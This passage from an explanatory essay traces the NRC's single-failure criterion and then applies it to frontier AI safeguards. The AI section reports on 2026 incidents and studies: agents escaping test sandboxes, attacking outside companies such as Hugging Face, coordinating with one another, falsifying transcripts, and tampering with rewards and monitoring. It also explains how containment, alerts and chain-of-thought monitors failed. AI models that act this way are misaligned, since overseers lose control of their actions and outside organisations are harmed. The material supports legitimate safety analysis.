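| Reduction from the second train | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The second train reduces risk 10,000 times as much for the common accident as for the rare one. If both are design-basis events, the criterion requires a backup for each. It does not require a third train for the common accident, even though one core-damage accident in 10,000 years may still be too many.

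### The NRC's 2005 study of alternatives

In March 2003 the NRC's commissioners asked for a study of alternatives to the criterion for emergency core cooling, and the staff widened it to every safety function in the plant. They used risk models of American reactors to estimate how redundancy in different systems affected core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year at one reactor.

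In *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter reviewing the staff's work, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that the effect of reducing redundancy varied by two orders of magnitude from system to system. It greatly increased the frequency of core damage in some systems and barely changed it in others. The committee concluded that the criterion could impose an unnecessary burden with little benefit. It added that the accidents used in the traditional analysis were sometimes so rare that they might contribute little to risk.

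The committee also thought the criterion had sometimes required too little. Redundancy alone might not protect a plant against failures with a common cause, several independent failures, faults in supporting equipment or multiple human errors. The NRC had already added requirements to cover some of these gaps, including one after Three Mile Island to make auxiliary feedwater more reliable. But the committee said the search for the worst single failure had led engineers to study a design's weaknesses systematically and had generally produced robust plants.

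These results come from risk models, and a backup that looks worthless in a model may still matter in an accident the model leaves out. The hundredfold spread is therefore good evidence that redundancy is worth more in some systems than in others, but weaker evidence that any particular backup is unnecessary.

*SECY-05-0138* (2005), a paper from NRC staff to the commissioners, set out three alternatives. In its letter, the committee compares them with a baseline of keeping the criterion and considering changes case by case.

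| Approach | What would change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The NRC would change the criterion only for specific issues, such as the largest pipe breaks | The requirements might remain inconsistent |
| Alternative 1: revise the accident list | Applicants could omit sufficiently rare accidents and assumed failures, and might have to add more frequent ones | Applicants would have to show that everything they omitted was rare in total |
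| Alternative 2: grade the systems | Safety equipment that contributes little to risk could have less redundancy | The change could also affect the accident analysis |
| Alternative 3: set reliability targets | Functions needed more often would have more redundancy and diversity | The NRC would have to define what counts as missing a target |

Alternative 3 addresses the comparison between Designs A and B most directly, because each would have to meet a reliability target. But the regulator would find such a target hard to enforce, whereas an inspector can see at once that a plant lacks a second pump. If the target is one failure in 1,000 demands and operators test the system monthly, 1,000 tests take 83 years. A system that fails ten times as often as the target allows would still have about an 89 percent chance of passing all twelve tests in a year.

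The staff did not recommend any of the alternatives, and the committee agreed that choosing one would be premature. It advised the staff to ask plant owners and other interested parties whether the benefits would justify the cost.

According to Margaret Doane's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation Block Valves* (2019), which she wrote as the NRC's executive director for operations, the commissioners then let the staff publish its technical report for comment. They also made the work part of a wider plan to base Part 50 more on risk. In a 2006 notice, the NRC said it was considering an optional set of rules called Part 53, and the commissioners wanted that effort to include alternatives to the criterion. A year later the staff advised against new rules until someone identified a specific need, and the commissioners agreed, leaving the criterion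 unchanged.

### Davis-Besse and the accidents nobody assumed

A single-failure analysis begins with a list of design-basis events and adds one failure to each. On June 9, 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had an accident that did not fit this pattern. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, the plant was running at 90 percent power when it lost part of its feedwater. The reactor shut down, and the plant then lost the rest of its feedwater. Both steam generators boiled dry, so pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened and closed twice, but it was slow to close after opening a third time, so the pressure fell rapidly.

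Davis-Besse had two auxiliary feedwater pumps for this situation. An operator who meant to start them early pressed the wrong buttons, which triggered the response to a broken steam line and shut off the water to both steam generators. Both pumps then ran too fast and automatically shut down, and operators could not reopen the valves in their supply lines from the control room. Workers restored the water by hand at the equipment before the core was damaged.

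The NRC's follow-up included conventional questions about redundancy. *Issue 122* lists a common-mode failure of the isolation valves among the most urgent concerns. In *Schedule for Resolving Generic Issue No. 125.II.1*, Harold Denton, head of the agency's reactor office, included among 29 longer-term tasks a review of existing auxiliary feedwater systems for single failures.

A staff memo from November 1985 went further and questioned the criterion and the accident list. NRC's *Issue 123* records four concerns:

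- a fault in a supporting system, such as electric power or cooling water, might both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to respond to it;
- the time limits for repairs might be too generous because they came from a flawed accident analysis;
- the licensing rules did not adequately cover the more probable common causes;
- one human error might do more damage than any single component failure.

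The concern about repairs is that outages in different systems can combine to endanger a plant. A plant might have one valve out of service in its high-pressure injection system and another in its low-pressure system. Each outage could be within its own time limit, but together they could leave the plant one active failure away from core damage. An engineer who checked the systems separately could miss this.

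The NRC's staff answered these concerns without changing the criterion. The staff found that the links between systems differed from plant to plant and that risk assessments of individual plants were effective at finding them. From 1988 the NRC had each owner examine its plant for such weaknesses. A later maintenance rule called for owners to consider all the equipment out of service at the same time. The staff decided that these and other programs covered the concerns, so it dropped the issue.

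Its answer on human error was less convincing. The staff reported that no single human error in the operating record had both started an accident and disabled the safety systems needed to respond. Several risk studies had also found that accidents started by a single human error contributed little to the risk of core damage. But the staff noted that Davis-Besse, the event that raised the question, had involved two human errors and a flawed control system, so a search for single errors would have missed it.

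### The NuScale valve

In 2019 the NRC had to decide whether to enforce the criterion when an analysis by the applicant, NuScale Power, indicated that the core would survive the failure. NuScale had designed a small reactor with five main emergency-cooling valves. When these open, steam escapes into the containment, condenses and flows back to the reactor as water. If they open while the pressure is still high, the reactor loses water quickly.

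A smaller block valve controls the timing of each main valve. As Doane describes the system, a loss of control power at high pressure tends to open the main valves, and each block valve must close immediately to prevent this. Once the pressure falls, the block valve reopens and lets the main valve open. The power supply was not safety-grade, so the accident analysis had to assume that it failed.

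In the most demanding case, one main valve opens by mistake at high pressure and the other four block valves have to close. NuScale assumed that all four would close. NRC staff calculated that if one did not, two main valves would be open and the fuel might exceed its temperature limits.

NuScale argued that the closing of a block valve should count as a passive function, as the movement of a simple check valve did under the NRC's 1977 practice. It said this practice required only a qualitative comparison with similar valves, not reliability data. The NRC staff replied that the block valve was more complicated than a check valve, had no operating history and had undergone limited testing. Hot water might flash into steam inside it, and it had to seal on the first attempt. The staff also rejected the argument that a failure was not credible if the valve met engineering codes, since the same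 argument would seem to remove the need for redundant pumps.

NuScale had a better argument about consequences. Its risk assessment indicated that the core would avoid damage even if a block valve failed, and because the calculation assumed that failure, the result did not depend on an optimistic failure rate. However, NuScale defined core damage as fuel cladding above 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It also expected a main valve to open by mistake at some point in a plant's life, and for such events the design rules set a stricter standard, that the fuel should not be damaged at all. The dispute was therefore mainly about the margin before fuel damage, and there was less reason to think that an exemption would make a meltdown likely.

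The staff gave the commissioners three options: let applicants exclude an active failure if the whole scenario was unlikely enough, apply the criterion to the block valve, or grant NuScale an exception. NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers* dates their decision to July 2, 2019. The commissioners told the staff to review the accident analysis without assuming that a block valve would fail to close.

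They also told the staff to apply risk-informed principles in any licensing review or other regulatory decision where strict use of a deterministic rule, such as the single-failure criterion, is unnecessary for reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The criterion remained in the regulations, but reviewers could no longer treat it as decisive in every case.

### Part 53 and the revisions of 2025 and 2026

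The NRC revived Part 53 after Congress ordered a new framework for advanced reactors in 2019. It finished the rule in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

Reactors licensed under Part 53 do not have to meet the single-failure criterion. The NRC's guide to the rule, *Part 53*, explains that the criterion does not explicitly account for how much a component matters to risk or to the overall safety case. The rule relies instead on risk evaluations, defence in depth and monitoring of plant performance.

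The approach comes largely from the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry-led effort that the US energy department helped to fund. Doane explains that an applicant using this approach estimates the frequency and consequences of many accident sequences, including some with several failures. She describes it as an extension of the 2005 alternative that combined redundancy, diversity and reliability. The applicant would include the accidents in both Design A and Design B, and would estimate a higher frequency for B's.

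Part 53 still has a rule against relying on a single layer of defence, but it applies to the plant as a whole. Its definition of defence in depth, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, calls for at least two independent layers so that "no single layer of defense, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". A designer may therefore be able to justify a valve without a backup, but not a plant whose safety depends on one barrier.

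Applicants may continue to use Parts 50 and 52, where the criterion still applies. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, which responded to a presidential order of May 2025, would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without an exemption and use risk-informed alternatives to many other requirements. Power Magazine reported that NRC chairman Ho Nieh called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". The proposal was still not final in early October 2026.

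It would also let the owner of an operating plant use risk figures to decide whether a modification needs the NRC's approval. According to the ACRS, the modification would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly frequency of core damage to avoid needing approval. In the earlier example, removing the second train would add 9 × 10⁻⁸ for the rare accident, which is well within the limit, and 9 × 10⁻⁴ for the common one, which is 1,800 times the limit. Even below the limit, the owner would have to keep adequate defence in depth and safety margins.

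### What remains of the case for the rule

Supporters of the criterion can point out that it works without failure data. NRC reviewers could ask what would happen if NuScale's block valve stuck, even though no plant had ever used such a valve. A risk assessment needs a failure rate for the valve, which engineers have to infer from other equipment or expert judgment. This advantage holds despite the criticism, but it applies only to assuming a failure. The staff has usually wanted strong evidence before excluding one, and an applicant who wants an exception has to provide it, at least until the commissioners decide otherwise.

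The criterion also limits the damage from an optimistic estimate. To show with 95 percent confidence that Design A's part fails no more than once in ten million years, its maker would need about 30 million years of service without a failure. A hundred reactors with one such part each would take 300,000 years to accumulate that much service. The same number of reactors could show in 30 years that a part in Design B fails no more than once in 1,000 years. If the estimate for A were wrong and its part failed once in 10,000 years, A would be a hundred times as dangerous as B instead of ten times safer.

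This is the best reply to the calculation that counts against the rule, because nobody can confirm the reliability figure that makes A look safer. But the figure for B assumes that failures are independent, and an applicant can be as optimistic about independence as about a failure rate. In aviation, an optimistic severity grade can keep the ban from applying at all, as the 737 MAX showed.

A smaller advantage is that the criterion is easy to check. A reviewer can trace a pipe on a drawing and find the valve that has no backup, without reproducing a risk model with thousands of inputs. The answer is also yes or no, so the criterion is easier to enforce than a reliability target. However, people first have to agree on what counts as a system, a component and an active failure. The NRC's staff formally asked NuScale about the block valve in May 2017, and the question took more than two years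 to settle.

Finally, supporters argue that redundancy protects against failures missing from the risk model. It does so when an unpredicted fault is confined to one train, but not in an event like Davis-Besse, where mistakes and equipment faults cut off the water from both pumps. Risk assessments can reveal some of the ways trains fail together, although they too depend on what analysts think to include.

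The criticism therefore shows that the criterion fails as a measure of risk and as a guide to where another backup would help most. There is still a narrower case for using the criterion as a minimum requirement where data are poor and a failure would be serious, with risk analysis to find the accidents it misses. Aviation regulators already combine a single-failure requirement with risk analysis.

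New reactor designs are the hardest test of this case, because their failure estimates rest on the least operating experience and the NRC wrote Part 53 for them. The ACRS raised a related concern about the July 2026 proposal, whose draft guidance stated that compliance with Part 50 or 52 inherently provides adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for the large water-cooled reactors that Part 50 was written for, but not automatically for plants with unfamiliar coolants and passive safety systems. The extra requirements on blackouts and failed shutdowns came from experience with older plants and might miss the weaknesses of new ones. The committee asked the staff to specify when such designs need a separate defence-in-depth assessment.

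## Layered safeguards at AI developers and how they failed in 2026

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also work with unfamiliar designs and little failure data. They rely on several layers of safeguards, which some of them call defence in depth. In 2026, models from several companies got past these layers during safety tests and broke into other organizations' computers. The later investigations provide unusually detailed evidence on whether the layers are independent.

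### What developers say they have in place

Developers first train a model to behave safely, such as by rewarding it for staying within its instructions. The training tasks can undermine this, because a task that a model can pass by cheating rewards it for cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring. During the freeze, its staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use.

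Once a model is in public use, filters check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's filters block requests and answers that involve writing malware, for example. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has similar filters. It also gives its coding models standing instructions to stay within bounds, and offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before the first one takes them.

Monitors check records of a model's actions for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Developers test and train models in sandboxes, which are computing environments walled off from other systems and usually from the internet. They also protect a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the systems that store the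 weights. People investigate alerts and decide whether to stop a model.

Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it as a way to prevent misuse. OpenAI went further in its August 2026 report on the attack described below, calling for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective.

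Independence between safeguards is a goal, and the evidence for it is thin. Neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's post includes a measurement of how often two safeguards fail in the same case. OpenAI tested some safeguards separately. In preliminary experiments, its standard instructions and the software around the model made it more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task. In other experiments, the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions. Multiplying the two effects would be valid only if the reviewer did equally well on the attempts that the instructions and software fail to prevent, and those may be the hardest to recognize.

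One mistake can also weaken two layers. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained the model on its chain of thought in some training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning, so an error in training could also make monitoring less effective.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Dung and Mai asked which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. These techniques aim to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. The comparison covers seven:

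- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the highly rated ones;
- AI feedback, in which another model rates the answers against written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty;
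- iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker models and uses the combined result to train a stronger one;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They judged each technique against seven of these conditions, using published research and argument. Their summary comes to this:

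| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's cost or lost performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | None |
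| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behavior in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Models carry the wrong lesson from safety training into new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

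Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions. They are also among the easiest to adopt because they fit the way developers already build models. A developer could therefore use all three and still have no backup if, for example, the model had learned to pretend.

Adding representation engineering, which also requires few resources, would leave two conditions that could defeat all four techniques: the model starts pretending early, or it learns the wrong lesson from training. Pairing representation engineering with debate would leave only the second condition, so Dung and Mai call for more research on combining the two. However, they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model, and the more promising pair therefore depends on a technique that may not work in practice.

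The summary does not always match the text. The summary lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to early pretence or collusion, but according to the text, models trained this way may be prone to both. The text also treats extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the summary lists it as unclear whether it is one. Going by the text, early pretence threatens five of the seven techniques instead of four.

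A more basic limit is that two techniques can share a failure condition without failing together. Both may be vulnerable to a deceptive model, yet one might catch a model that the other misses. Dung and Mai assign no probabilities, so their table cannot provide the shared fraction needed for a reliability calculation. They call the analysis exploratory and uncertain, and their lists are samples. They also leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently.

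Some experiments support the concern. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together could not remove a hidden trigger for bad behavior. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public Claude models.

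In that experiment, one fault in training led the model to attack both the sandbox and the monitoring. Engineers who assumed the three layers were independent would have missed this link. But Anthropic deliberately chose the flawed tasks and simulated the systems under attack, so the experiment shows what such a model would attempt, but not how often real safeguards would stop it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

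In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, copies that use software tools over many steps, and OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

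Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

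Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

The agents also showed that copies of a model offer little protection against one another. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined, although they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. A fault in one copy was likely to be present in the others, as with two computers running the same program.

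OpenAI's report describes several safeguards that could have prevented or stopped the attack.

| Safeguard | Status during the tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous cyber requests | Off, to measure the models' full ability | OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' responses |
| Standard instructions and review of risky actions | Not in use | Later experiments suggest they would have made an attack less likely |
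| Separation between agents | In place | Agents communicated through a shared service |
| Network isolation | In place | Agents reached the internet through the same service |
| Security alerts | In place | They flagged suspicious activity on June 27, July 5 and July 19 |
| Human response | In place | Staff let the tests continue in June and resumed them on July 7 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Used mainly for internal coding, not research | OpenAI says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

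The last claim comes from applying a monitor to an incident that OpenAI had already studied. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, but incident response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance. Tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents were back on the internet.

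Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

### One failure or several?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "combination" of unexpected coordination between agents, previously unknown software flaws and indirect network paths. This description suggests several failures but does not establish that they were independent or that each was necessary.

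The shared service let agents install software without direct internet access. It also became the weak point in both the barrier between agents and the barrier around the network, like the tank in the two-pump system. Agents reached the internet through it on July 8, a day before OpenAI's chronology records any agent taking control of the machine that hosted its sandbox, so they probably did not need to breach that machine to reach the internet. If so, compromising one service was enough to defeat the containment, even if compromising it took more than one software flaw.

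The attack as a whole involved more failures. Alerts had given people a chance to stop the tests, so the response also had to fail. The agents then had to get past Hugging Face's own defenses, which OpenAI did not control. An analyst could count one failure if considering only the sandbox, but would count at least two if including the alerts and the staff.

The safeguards that OpenAI switched off belong in neither count, because they did not fail. Their absence resembles a pump out for repair. OpenAI removed them because filters would have hidden what the models could do. But this made the tests depend more heavily on containment, when OpenAI did not yet know the models' abilities.

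The published investigations do not establish how many safeguards had to fail for the incident to occur. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from review, and OpenAI's report does not identify which combinations of failures would have been sufficient. A fault tree could answer the question, but analysts would first have to decide whether an on-call engineer who lets a test continue counts as a failed safeguard.

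The two reports also leave some doubt about whether the records that monitors read are reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The statements may refer to different records. METR saw only small tests, and the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automatic scorer rather than human reviewers. Still, if an agent can change the record a monitor reads, the monitor is not fully independent of the agent.

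OpenAI has since removed the shared service from its research environment. Its new design assumes that an attacker may compromise any one service or computer, and uses independent layers to reduce the chance that a "single failure" gives access to other systems. High-risk tests are to have one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

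The pause rule addresses the mistake of June 27 more directly than another monitor would, because it changes what happens when people are unsure. The two network layers will help only if they do not share software or administrator accounts, and OpenAI has not yet published evidence on whether they do. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

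### Misconfigured tests at several companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out.

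These incidents come closer to a true single failure. Anthropic later wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. As at OpenAI, the usual filters were off. Nobody had checked the internet connection thoroughly enough before the tests, and no monitor stopped the tests while they were running.

The same misunderstanding weakened a second barrier, the model's own judgment. Anthropic believed the environment was sealed, so it told Claude in the instructions that this was a simulation with no internet access. Claude therefore had a reason to treat the real companies it reached as part of the exercise. On the 737 MAX, the false sensor reading similarly misled the pilots who were meant to correct for it.

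Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real system but continued;
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation;
- a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after breaking in.

The last case suggests that training can provide some protection when containment fails, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents with different tasks. A designer could not count on training as a barrier, because it worked late in one case and not at all in the other two.

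The open connection was also a latent failure. Anthropic at first dated the earliest incidents to April, and neither of the two organizations it had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic did not discover it until August.

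Checking a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find such rare events. Suppose that reviewers had examined a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs. The chance of including at least one of the six bad ones would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percent. A direct check of the internet connection before each test could have found the fault without waiting for a model to use it.

### One contractor behind several breaches

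The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July took place in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Irregular also ran the environments in a case that Meta disclosed and in a separate OpenAI case reported on August 4. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three companies reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests.

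Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that one issue affected a few of the company's customers. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for a test without realizing that it matched a real website. Because internet access was on, some models attacked the real site instead of the simulated one.

Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three, only one of which involved the matching name. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the open connection was the shared cause and the matching name was one of several ways the connection led to harm. Irregular does not name its customers, so it is unclear from its account whether the misconfigured test that Google disclosed had the same origin.

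Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI shared a contractor, which was a common cause of failure that none of them could have found by examining only its own safeguards. When one outside tester serves several developers, a mistake in the tester's environment can expose all of them, even though each might have regarded the tester as an additional check on its models. Nuclear plants that buy the same valve have a similar problem, but their owners can look up the valve's failures at other plants. Irregular now wants clearer arrangements for sharing information about incidents, including transcripts.

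The contractor did not cause every breach. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own research environment and involved previously unknown software flaws. In another case, Anthropic says, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so no network barrier failed when the model took unauthorized actions.

In both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents, developers had also switched off the filters, and the tests rewarded persistence. Agents often went outside their task when they could not complete it as intended. Many of OpenAI's tasks appear to have been impossible, and in two of Anthropic's incidents Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target. A broken task can therefore make a model more likely to look for a way out of the sandbox when the developer has removed other protection.

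Monitoring such tests is difficult because the models are supposed to behave like attackers. Irregular says most existing tools flag legitimate test activity as dangerous. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. If so, some tests will deliberately run without the network barrier and will have to rely on the remaining safeguards.

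Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced filters to verify that the test environment is isolated before each test and to confirm that the task is solvable. Testers should also state the boundaries in the prompt and run a monitor that can end the test. Several of these checks could catch the same mistake. However, the monitor relies on a description of what the test allows. If the developer and the contractor misunderstand those limits in the same way, the prompt and the monitor will both contain the error.

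## A single-failure rule for frontier AI, stated and tested

AI researchers and developers have borrowed ideas from nuclear and aviation safety, including layered protection and safety cases. Some also call for independent safeguards. None of the proposals discussed below states a single-failure rule.

### What researchers and developers have proposed

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) starts from the NRC's definition of defence in depth and recommends that developers use several independent measures for each high-priority category of safety work.

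Their example of what can go wrong is a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, but the accident defeated three of them. The fall disengaged one and the breakup of the airplane made two more ineffective, so a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. Reviewers would presume the system unsafe unless the developer argued convincingly that it was safe. In an illustrative safety case, the developer has to show that the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. This is a probability limit, like aviation's one in a billion. A developer could claim to meet it with one very good safeguard,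 and nobody could confirm the claim from operating experience alone.

Safety cases spread partly because engineers had lost confidence in fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics said that such rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of a whole system. A single-failure rule for AI would be another fixed rule with the same weakness. But a regulator could make the rule one of the objectives a safety case has to meet, and leave the developer to argue how its design meets that objective.

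According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Most AI safety cases are arguments, made at release, that tests found no dangerous behavior. In aerospace, the argument is based on engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A single-failure analysis belongs to that older method because engineers can do it on a design before anyone builds it.

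In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that engineers cannot understand a learned component nearly as completely as traditional assurance requires. They recommend relying less on the component by surrounding it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes.

Developers have moved in the same direction. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers typically layer several complementary measures. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation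 or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closest to a single-failure rule. It describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. Reducing dependence is a weaker aim than eliminating it, and the statement does not commit OpenAI to showing that any two layers fail independently.

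### A draft rule and its terms

The following rule is this reference's own construction. It combines the reactor rule's concern with safeguards, the airliner rule's concern with outcomes and the FAA's burden of proof:

> Each listed catastrophic outcome must be prevented despite any single failure, and despite any set of failures that the developer has not shown to be independent.

A reactor analysis assumes a broken pipe and then adds a failure. An AI analysis would likewise assume a starting event, such as a malicious user request or a model's attempt to leave its sandbox. The developer would then have to show that the outcome does not follow even if one safeguard fails.

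An *outcome* is an event on a list that a regulator or standards body fixes in advance. One possible threshold comes from OpenAI's framework for complying with AI laws, which covers incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The draft rule applies to the last event that the developer can prevent, such as a user obtaining workable instructions for a biological weapon or an agent gaining control of computers outside its sandbox. If the rule applied to deaths, a developer could count the police or the difficulty of growing a virus as a safeguard. Fixing the list in advance keeps developers from grading the severity of their own hazards, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX.

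A *safeguard* is a measure that can prevent the outcome by itself once the starting event has happened. A pump that delivers half the water a reactor needs does not count as a train, and a filter that stops half of all dangerous requests should not count as a safeguard. The regulator would have to set a minimum, such as stopping 99 percent of attempts by skilled testers. Terms of use would not count because, although they may make malicious requests rarer, they cannot stop one.

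A *failure* is any case where a safeguard does not stop the outcome. An attacker may trick the model, training may have taught it the wrong lesson, an engineer may have switched off a filter, or an employee may decide that an alert can wait. This definition is broader than the FAA's, which separates failures from errors. That distinction is hard to apply to a learned model because it has no complete specification. When the model gives a harmful answer, nobody can reliably tell whether it malfunctioned or did what its training taught it to do.

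*Independence* means the same as in the other industries, and the developer has to prove it. One kind of evidence is a list of everything that two safeguards share, such as data, servers or staff. For example, OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for stopping models, runs in the infrastructure that generates the models' output. OpenAI says the system does not rely on each research project to build its own shutdown mechanism, so a mistake in one project's code should not disable it.

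Some of OpenAI's monitoring is harder to separate from the model. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text. These classifiers might detect intentions that never appear in the model's answers. But a change in training could alter both the model's behavior and the internal patterns the classifiers look for.

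A *safe state* is a condition in which the outcome can no longer follow from the starting event. For most uses, this means the model stops producing output. OpenAI's Control Room is designed to fail into this state. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it answers. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. Stopping a model on command can take up to 35 seconds, because the servers store earlier permissions for a short time.

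Unlike a reactor that has been shut down, a stopped model needs no cooling, so in that respect a safe state is easier to reach. But stopping the model doesn't help if someone has already copied its weights, or if an agent has installed a program on another company's computer. Safeguards against those outcomes have to act before anything leaves the developer's systems.

The draft rule also has to cover safeguards that are out of service. If a developer switches off its filters to measure what a model can do, as several did before the 2026 breaches, the remaining safeguards must still withstand one failure. If they can't, the developer would have to add another safeguard or postpone the test.

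### Three safeguards that may count as one

Suppose that a fictional developer sells access to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It has three safeguards:

- the model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests;
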